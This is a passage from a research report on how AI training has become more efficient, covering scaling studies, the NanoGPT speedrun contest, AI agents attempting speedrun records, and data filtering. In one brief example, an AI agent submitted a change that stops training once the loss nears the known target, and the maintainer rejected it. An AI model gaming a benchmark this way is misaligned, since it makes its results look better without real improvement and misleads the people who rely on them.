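| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much computation per pass as AlexNet but needed an eleventh as many passes. One important idea behind the later networks was batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range during training. In its original test, it cut the computation for one network 14-fold. The last step in the table, EfficientNet, was partly automated. Its designers credited much of its performance to architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs.

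The 44-fold total is sensitive to details of training. AlexNet's accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points over the last 28 of its 90 training passes, and stopping before those passes would have reduced the total to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the rate at which the newer networks' training steps shrank, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. They still think 44-fold is probably too low, because it leaves out AlexNet's advance over earlier methods.

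### Language models, 2014 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses test results for more than 200 language models, mostly from published sources, instead of retraining old models. Each model had to predict text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The score is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next.

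They assumed that the loss L depends on the model's size and its training data:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of tokens of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants to be fitted. To allow for progress, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each token count for more every year, as if newer models had more parameters and more training text than they do.

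In the main fit, parameters became about 6% more effective a year and data about 146%. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the two gains multiply, and overall efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year (1.06 × 2.46). The computation needed for a given loss therefore halves every eight or nine months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The split between parameters and data is much less certain than the combined rate. Data may also have become more effective because the text improved, so in this report's terms the estimate covers software progress and not only algorithms.

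Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the factor of 22,000. Later papers often apply that factor to 2012–2023, the span of the whole dataset, which implies a slower rate. Halving the computation every eight months is a gain of 2.8 times a year, but a gain of 22,000 times over eleven years would be only 2.5 times a year.

No comparison in the dataset shows a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000. Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive and warn that some improvements may work only at large scale, while others may stop helping there.

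### Better labs or better years

The fit also assumes that everyone has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is implausible and could bias the result in either direction.

If the labs with the most data also have the best methods, the fit attributes to data some gains that came from methods. It therefore overstates how much dataset growth contributed to improvement over time, and its estimate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high if labs with weaker methods make up for them by using more data. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, a moderate correlation between data and methods produced an estimate of 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

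Nobody knows which case applies, but one comparison suggests an overestimate. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent on data, while Ho and colleagues found 0.04. They divide by β to calculate the yearly rate, so the experimental value would make it about nine times smaller. The effectiveness of data would then have grown by about 10% a year instead of 146%.

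Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest that the difference is related to the sizes of the models in their data. But in a later article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Removing improvements one at a time

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which model gets which method. Gundlach and colleagues used experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain. Unless stated otherwise, their figures here come from the second version of their paper, dated November 2026.

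Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, an architecture from 2017 in which each token can draw directly on every earlier token. The leading architecture before it was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier ones.

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation the model then needed.

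| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network, not after | 1.87 |
| Using the AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Marking word positions by rotation instead of added waves | 1.44 |
| Using a newer activation function, SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Changing how the size of training steps falls over time | under 1.05 |

Plain gradient descent moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, while AdamW also adjusts the size of the step for each parameter. An activation function is a simple operation that lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships.

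Multiplying such gains together overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate losses gives 3.55. They measured a 7.9-fold gain from replacing an LSTM with a modern Transformer, whereas multiplication gives 21.7. They suggest that components work best with others of their own generation, so an old component does more harm in a modern network than it did in its original one.

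They then included estimates from other papers for changes that are hard to test in small models: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenisers, which split text into tokens. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Multiplying these factors by 7.9 gives a total of about 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

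### Gains that grow with scale

The missing factor could come from improvements that help large models more than small ones. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers ranging from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. They took 1.9 as the unavoidable loss, since text is never fully predictable, and measured how quickly the rest fell as they increased the computation, C.

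The avoidable loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is computation. If the Transformer's computation rises tenfold, the LSTM's has to rise by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to reduce its avoidable loss by the same proportion. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its computation.

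Later refinements made little difference to this slope. A Transformer with four older design choices had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. Switching the optimiser from AdamW to gradient descent hardly changed the slope either, though training became less stable.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how developers divided their computation between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found a better balance, known as Chinchilla after their model.

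With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a 2023-scale budget, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give these two plans:

- Under Kaplan's rule, a model has about 50 billion parameters and trains on 43 billion tokens.
- Under the Chinchilla rule, it has about 6 billion parameters and trains on 370 billion tokens.

The Chinchilla plan is 3.7 times as efficient at this budget, but only about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. This gain is calculated rather than measured in new training runs. It agrees fairly well with Ho and colleagues' estimates of 1.75 times for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 times for Google's much larger PaLM.

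Extending both trends to 2023 gives the following total.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Grows with scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 | Yes |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | Yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | No |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The 3,360-fold gain averages 2.1-fold a year over eleven years and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

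The first version of the paper, from 2025, gave a total of 6,930, with 91% of it scale-dependent. A 2026 conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still uses this older total.

For small models, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became only about 20 times more efficient in eleven years, or about 30% a year. That is slower than hardware improved, and not far above the 22% a year that Koch and colleagues measured for mixed-integer solvers, a field decades older.

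### The choice of baseline

The choice of reference algorithm matters so much because some gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat a mixture-of-experts Transformer as twice as efficient as an ordinary "dense" Transformer at every scale. If a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, increasing only the computation, each year's model has a gain of 2 relative to a dense Transformer, so progress measured against that reference is 0% a year.

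The same models improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because each training run is larger than the last and LSTMs fall further behind as runs get larger. A chart of these gains would look like steady innovation, even though the developer has invented nothing since the first model.

Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind. A commenter on his post objected that Ho and colleagues had data on models of many sizes after 2018, so they should have found no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same computation.

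That answer is hard to confirm because newer models also tend to be larger, which makes the effects of date and size hard to separate. The main fit also gives every architecture the same slope, so it can't represent an advantage of Transformers over LSTMs that grows with scale. Ho and colleagues did try versions in which the slopes changed over time, and these fitted the data nearly as well.

### A test at two sizes

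Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had drawn a similar distinction some months earlier in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call an improvement compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only with large amounts of computation, and compute-independent if it helps at every scale. They tested several improvements on two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

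| Change | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The previous two plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing information between parts of the network. Sanderson and colleagues had classed both as compute-dependent. Both did better in the larger model, where they reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, so their gains should have been at least 1 by the study's definition.

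The other changes were supposed to be compute-independent, but their combined gain fell from about 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one. They may matter less as models grow, or the larger model may have been further from finishing, since both trained for the same 50,000 steps. Two model sizes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The combined gains were also close to the products of the individual gains, 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger. Gundlach and colleagues found much more overlap between improvements, so how well gains combine seems to depend on the improvements tested and the starting model.

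### How reliable is the total?

The largest LSTM and Transformer runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the slopes produce very large errors in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues varied the 0.026 gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The 22,000-fold estimate lies inside that range, so the experiments can't rule it out.

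Other estimates of the Transformer's advantage vary widely too.

| Source | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit across language models | 7.2 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Translation, against rival systems of 2017 | 20 to 50 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation, against a 2014 system | 61 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, against an LSTM at 2023 scale | 352 |

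Much of the spread comes from differences in scale and task, but the first and last rows also differ on the more basic question of whether the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, the advantage is almost the same at 10²² FLOP as at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues find that it keeps growing. Training a few large LSTMs would settle much of this, but nobody has much reason to pay for them.

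Poor tuning of the LSTMs could also have exaggerated the difference. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and checked that a second LSTM layer didn't help. But they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. They concede that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Similarly, researchers long thought plain gradient descent was far worse than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

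The allowance for mixture of experts may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two papers that estimate the gain from mixture of experts. One puts it at 7 times for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20 times for 10²⁰ FLOP, and both find that it grows with scale. The estimates differ widely, but either would increase the scale-dependent share of progress. Either would also undermine the example above, since the mixture-of-experts models would then show some growth even against a dense Transformer.

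The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out newer ideas such as the Muon optimiser. Byrnes roughly allows for these and guesses that architectures and optimisers have improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. That is about 30% a year. But he relies heavily on the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, so his guess is not independent support for it.

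### Research with a fixed amount of computation

If the stock of chips stopped growing and AI systems took over the search for better algorithms, scale-dependence could make rapid progress look either less or more likely.

The case for slower progress starts with the historical record. Using the first version's figures, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025, when training runs were growing, with a 155-fold gain if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Even that slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers, and a research programme can't count on finding another change like it.

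Large runs may also be necessary for discovering improvements. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable improvements looked unimpressive, or even harmful, in small models, so AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might discard their best ideas. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of automated research, replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago.

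Progress could be faster than in the past if each level of computation makes a new set of improvements useful. Slow progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then be weak evidence of what researchers could find at 10²⁷. Scale-dependent improvements are also easier to notice in large runs, because their advantage is bigger. Labs that had already built up a large stock of chips might therefore find many ideas that nobody could have tested before, even if the stock then stopped growing.

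Much depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, and the record is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper slope with eight older GPUs in three days, though they knew what to look for. Kaplan's mistaken rule, however, stood for two years. Byrnes suggests that it lasted partly because the error did little harm until models became very large, and partly because exposing it took many expensive training runs. An AI system that could run only small experiments might have kept the rule for longer.

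Scale-dependence can also inflate estimates of the returns to research effort, because they may credit researchers with gains that came partly from larger training runs. This is one reason Epoch AI's Ho thinks automated research is less likely to set off runaway progress than he had believed, though he doesn't rule it out. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

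## Contests to speed up small training runs

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips. The hardware never changes, so the contest shows what people can gain from better methods alone. In two years, the time saved by a new record has fallen from almost a third of the training time to less than 1%.

### Rules and records

Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a network until its loss on unseen text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, is 3.28 or lower. At a loss of 3.28, the network typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. They may change the network, the optimiser and the code, but not the stream of training text. Luck affects the loss, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that the average loss really meets the target.

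The target comes from researcher Andrej Karpathy's copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The copy has 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to train.

| Date | Minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding |
| October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimiser |
| October 2024 | 15.2 | New activation function, extra normalisation |
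| November 2024 | 8.2 | More shortcuts between layers |
| November 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention, a faster attention library |
| January 2025 | 2.99 | Several attention and optimiser changes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.33 | Sixteen smaller changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | Dozens of smaller changes |
| May 2026 | 1.35 | A learned correction to attention |

The later times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, from an April analysis by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), and from djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026).

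Up to January 2025, each new record cut the time by 13% on average. The next 56 records, up to March 2026, each cut it by an average of 1.3%. New records came almost as often as before, about every eight days compared with every six from October 2024 to January 2025, even though the record time stayed near three minutes until July 2025.

By the signs of maturity used earlier, the contest is maturing fast. Training became 15 times faster in the contest's first eight months, but only a further 2.1 times faster in the next 14. The later speedup is still about 90% a year, compared with 22% for mixed-integer solvers.

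The rapid early gains came mostly from applying existing ideas. METR sorted the first 77 records by origin and found that ideas imported from papers or libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and new inventions 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, but a third of the later ones were. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a post by a member of Gundlach's team, estimates that training a GPT-2-style model became about 1.6 times more efficient each year from 2019 to 2026. That compounds to 28-fold, close to the contest's 31-fold, so contestants applied years of existing ideas in a few months. Other new contests also start with large gains. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, on models for tabular data, the best record is already 81 times faster than the baseline.

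Speedups that contributors invent cost more than those they take from published research. In a July study, METR (2026) estimates that a 1% speedup cost about $200 of human work before January 2025 and about $2,500, or 16 hours, after that. The cost then stayed roughly level while the training time halved. These figures are rough because an AI model estimated the hours from the code, and METR scaled those estimates up to match what two contributors remembered. They also leave out the work behind any published research that contributors used.

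djdumpling and two classmates describe what a late record takes. They tried a couple of dozen changes, and most made training worse, because each replacement had to beat a component that others had tuned for months. The change that worked was an addition. It removes from each token's attention output the part that repeats what the token already carries, by an amount that each part of the attention layer learns for itself. This let them cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410 and saved 0.6 seconds.

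### Optimiser, architecture and systems code

Sorting the first twelve records by their main change gives a rough breakdown of the ninefold speedup to 5.03 minutes.

| Kind of change | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 2.3 |
| Muon and its refinements | 1.6 |
| Learning rate and rotary encoding | 1.4 |
| FlexAttention, with longer inputs | 1.4 |
| Newer PyTorch and lower-precision numbers | 1.15 |

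By early 2025, training time had fallen 15-fold and the amount of training text almost 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. Nearly all the speedup therefore came from learning more from each token. For the whole contest, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that gains that don't reduce FLOP contributed a factor of only about 1.1, though it relies on AI models' estimates of the FLOP. Karpathy's baseline already used fast kernels, which left less room to speed up the processing of each token.

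Systems code mattered more after the large gains had been made. Sixteen changes cut the training time to 2.33 minutes in 2025. The ten machine-learning changes saved roughly 19 seconds, and the six engineering changes saved roughly 9.

Muon is the contest's best-known invention. AdamW adjusts the step for each parameter separately, while Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole:

1. Average the recent gradients to get a proposed change to the matrix.
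2. Scale the change down. It acts along many independent directions, and some are much stronger than others.
3. Even out the strengths by applying the formula 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵ five times, where x is the strength of a direction.

Muon brings the strengths of different directions in an update close together. For example, strengths of 1 and 0.1 become about 0.70 and 0.71, so the weaker direction is no longer neglected. Muon does this using only matrix multiplications, because working out the directions themselves would be too slow. Jordan reports that models learn about 1.5 times as much from each token with Muon as with Adam, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time.

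### Results from AI agents

In mid-2025, AI agents often failed to reproduce known records, even with detailed hints. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 19 tasks, each of which gave them the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the next.

Between late 2025 and early 2026, four official records credited an agent alongside a person. METR rates the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) puts two of the gains at about 1.2% and 0.9%. Another agent, Station, noticed that compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. The teams did not disclose their computing costs, and nobody outside them knows how much people guided the agents.

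Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, is a much simpler system. It gives an agent a file to edit, a score to improve and a time limit for each experiment (Fortune, 2026). The agent tried about 700 changes over two days, testing each with about five minutes of training on one H100, and kept about 20. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the kept changes cut the time to match GPT-2 in Karpathy's nanochat project from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

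The company Prime Intellect tested agents on another track of the speedrun in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). This track counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. Claude Opus 4.7 got the count down to 2,930 steps, beating a human record of 2,990. The agents could read other contestants' submissions, and people stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

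Prime Intellect ran 18 models without internet access for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. The models started from a training run that took 3,290 steps, when the best human claim was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. The ranking is clearer than the exact scores, because two runs of the same model could be about 54 steps apart after a day.

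METR tested six models on the main track, starting from a record of 85.6 seconds. Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the code.

| Test | Starting point | Best result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, March | 2.02 hours | 11% less time | About $200 |
| Prime Intellect, May | Human record of 2,990 steps | 2% fewer steps | About $48,000 for two agents |
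| METR, July | 85.6 seconds | 1.5% less time | Up to $10,000 per model |
| Prime Intellect, August | 3,290 steps | 17% fewer steps | About $5,700 for the best run |

METR's costs include the language models. The other figures are estimates for chips alone, at $3.44 per chip-hour, a 2024 price for an H100. Prime Intellect used the newer H200, so its real costs were probably higher.

METR also estimated each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones. Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300, or about 22 hours of human work. That figure depends heavily on the estimated cost of human progress. The horizon would be $120 if people could gain 1% for $1,000, and $14,400 if the same gain cost them $10,000.

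AI developers run similar tests on their own models. Prime Intellect says that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol (the safety report published with the model) describes a test on the speedrun's main track that used one H100 for less than a day. Anthropic has its models optimise a small model on ordinary processors.

BestHub's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reports that an automated system from Recursive beat the speedrun's main record, which then stood at 79.7 seconds. On another benchmark, with a fixed training budget, the system beat the best community result by a margin equivalent to cutting training time by a factor of 1.3. Agents can therefore improve on the best human code, but in a test by Intology that Prime Intellect cites, they took about 2.7 days to recover less than a tenth of the progress that humans had made in five months.

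### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. A person is slower but can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples.

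Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 40 of them within a robot's reach. Each day the robot picks half of the reachable apples that remain, while a person working on an identical tree picks a tenth of all the apples that remain. After one day the robot has 20 apples and the person has 10. After five days the robot has about 39 and the person has about 41. In the next five days the robot picks only about one more apple, while the person picks about 24 more.

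The model implies that a developer should use agents first and switch to people when the returns from agents fall to the level of the returns from people. A better agent then brings a jump in progress but doesn't permanently speed it up.

METR's results partly fit. The weakest agents stopped early, but the newer ones kept gaining with each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars. Fable 5 made half of its improvement on the first day and the rest over almost eight more days. Its progress slowed sharply, but it isn't clear that it had reached its limit.

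There is stronger evidence that better models can find improvements that weaker models miss. After 24 hours in Prime Intellect's August test, GPT-5.5 had saved 56 training steps and Fable 5 had saved 280. But the models all found similar ideas. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did better largely because they tested ideas more carefully, repeated borderline experiments and revisited ideas that had failed. An agent may therefore miss an improvement because it can't tell a real gain from noise, not because the idea is too deep.

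The model also treats improvements as independent, but they interact. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. In the May test, agents needed new records set by people to keep improving, and when Prime Intellect required original ideas, the agents could not beat the baseline. People had opened new lines of research for the agents, which the basic model leaves out.

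It is less certain that people find the harder improvements and agents the easier ones. People invented Muon, while none of Prime Intellect's 153 agent runs in August produced a fundamentally new method. But METR found that the four records credited to agents looked much like randomly chosen human records from the same period. Most of the later human records are also small improvements.

### Which gains carry over to large models

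Muon has spread furthest. Cunningham and Shetty list three large models that use it: Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters), Arcee Trinity (400 billion) and GLM-4.5 (355 billion). These models are good evidence that Muon works at scale, but they don't show how much computation it saves.

Jordan tested a set of changes together by applying the October 2024 code to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The same code had made the small model train about 3.5 times as fast. The two figures use different measures, but they suggest that most of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in size.

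Many of nanochat's improvements also came from the speedrun, according to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026). He says nanochat could beat GPT-2 for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall. The changes that autoresearch found on a 12-layer model also worked on a 24-layer one. To be accepted into nanochat, a change must work at more than one model size.

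Some of the speedrun's gains probably won't transfer. Jordan expects this of changes that impose extra structure on the network, such as logit softcapping, which limits how extreme the network's raw predictions can be. Lowering that limit set a record in January 2025.

Agents' changes may transfer to other models less well than people's. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from METR's two best agents good enough to accept, but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. The maintainer rejected some changes outright, including one that stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. That helps only if the target is known in advance.

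Methods that might help large models can also fail in the contest. djdumpling's group tried several newer optimisers that average information over many steps, and all failed. One has a memory of tens of thousands of steps, while a record run now lasts about 1,450 steps. An agent that searched for better optimisers only on the speedrun would discard it, even if it worked well in longer training.

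## Training data and post-training

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun all use the same training text, but AI developers can change theirs. Gains from better data count as software progress but not algorithmic progress, and they may have been larger than those from better algorithms. Post-training has brought further gains that are harder to measure.

### The case for data

Most estimates of algorithmic progress subtract the effect of more computation from the total improvement in AI models and attribute the rest to algorithms. Anson Ho of Epoch AI illustrates a problem with this method by comparing GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. At his best guess of tenfold software progress a year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two networks don't look very different.

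Ho thinks better data explains much of this, and he credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for it. Developers used to train language models mostly on web pages they had done little to sort. They now process that text heavily and add material written by other models to teach particular skills. They also buy data from human experts, and Surge AI, a large supplier, earns about $1 billion a year. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, even though their architectures are almost the same.

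The same argument implies that some of the progress is narrow. Training on mathematics, code and exam questions raises scores on tests of those subjects. Llama 2 may still know more than newer models about old internet forums, but benchmarks don't cover that. Ho says this makes him only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent.

### Old and new data in old and new models

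A direct test is to train old and new models on both old and new data. An experiment published in September 2026 did this with one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025.

The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in their optimisers, position encodings, normalisation and activation functions. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

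The experimenters trained models with five amounts of computation, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best model size at each. The models had learned from different kinds of text, so the experimenters couldn't compare their losses on one set of text. They instead compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

| What changed, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Yearly factor |
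|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The gain from data was 3.2 times as large as the gain from model recipes, and made up about two-thirds of the two gains combined on a logarithmic scale. These separate gains are for 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the combined total comes from compounding the yearly factor over six years.

Multiplying the separate gains gives 44, about three times the combined figure. The experimenters describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores at one budget. But gains that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply when measured in computation, so the two separate gains shouldn't be multiplied together.

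The experimenters doubt that their result holds for large models. Much of the work on model design in those years stopped big training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. That work made larger budgets usable, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs. Small models also have little capacity to spare for poor text, so they may benefit more from careful text selection than large ones do.

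The measured value of a dataset also depends on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, which includes medical papers, patents and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The tests consist mainly of ordinary English prose, so they measure little of the benefit of a more varied collection. The experimenters also tuned mainly the peak learning rate, which makes the gains from model recipes less certain than their error bars suggest.

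Most of the collections are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Better selection from a fixed archive can't keep improving the training data indefinitely. The experiment left out ways of adding new data, such as paying experts or generating synthetic data.

### Filtering and scale

Filters remove web pages that look like spam, repetition or nonsense. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering still helps when computation is plentiful and text is scarce. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text.

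For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to beat four of the five filtered versions. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it beat all five after enough training.

Strict filtering leaves so little text that a long training run has to repeat it many times, and repetition helps much less after about four passes. Large models also seem able to learn from poor text without harm. Mohri and colleagues added documents with shuffled words to the training data, and a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it did with the original sample alone. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still shows that "France" and "Paris" are related.

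More text delays the point at which filtering stops helping. A billion-parameter model did better with unfiltered text after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues extend the trend to 240 trillion tokens and estimate that filtering would stop helping near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs. This extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in text.

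Filtering training data still improves models at present scales. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens did significantly better on eight tests when their training text was selected with a new filter rather than at random.

These results suggest that the gain from filtering shrinks as computation increases, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could keep benefiting from filtering. But an AI agent that tested filters only on very small models would choose ones too strict for large models.

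### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an early language model, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. Epoch AI points out that comparisons like this one, which implies a 33-fold gain in efficiency, usually leave out the computation used to train the larger model.

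Distillation also helps the leading developer less than it helps followers. If a developer's largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation could reproduce the resulting model with less compute, but it wouldn't produce a better one from another 10²⁵ FLOP. Ho adds that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, so distillation can't fully explain it.

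Synthetic data is training material that a model writes, whether or not that model is larger than the one it trains. Microsoft's small Phi models are a well-known example of its successful use. But Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often works less well than a mixture that includes some human writing. Synthetic data may therefore supplement human text without replacing it.

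### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Since late 2024, a lot of progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. It works best on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. A typical method works like this:

1. Give the model a problem and have it write 16 answers, each with its reasoning.
2. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
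3. Subtract the average score. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. Adjust the model to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.
5. Repeat with other problems.

If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

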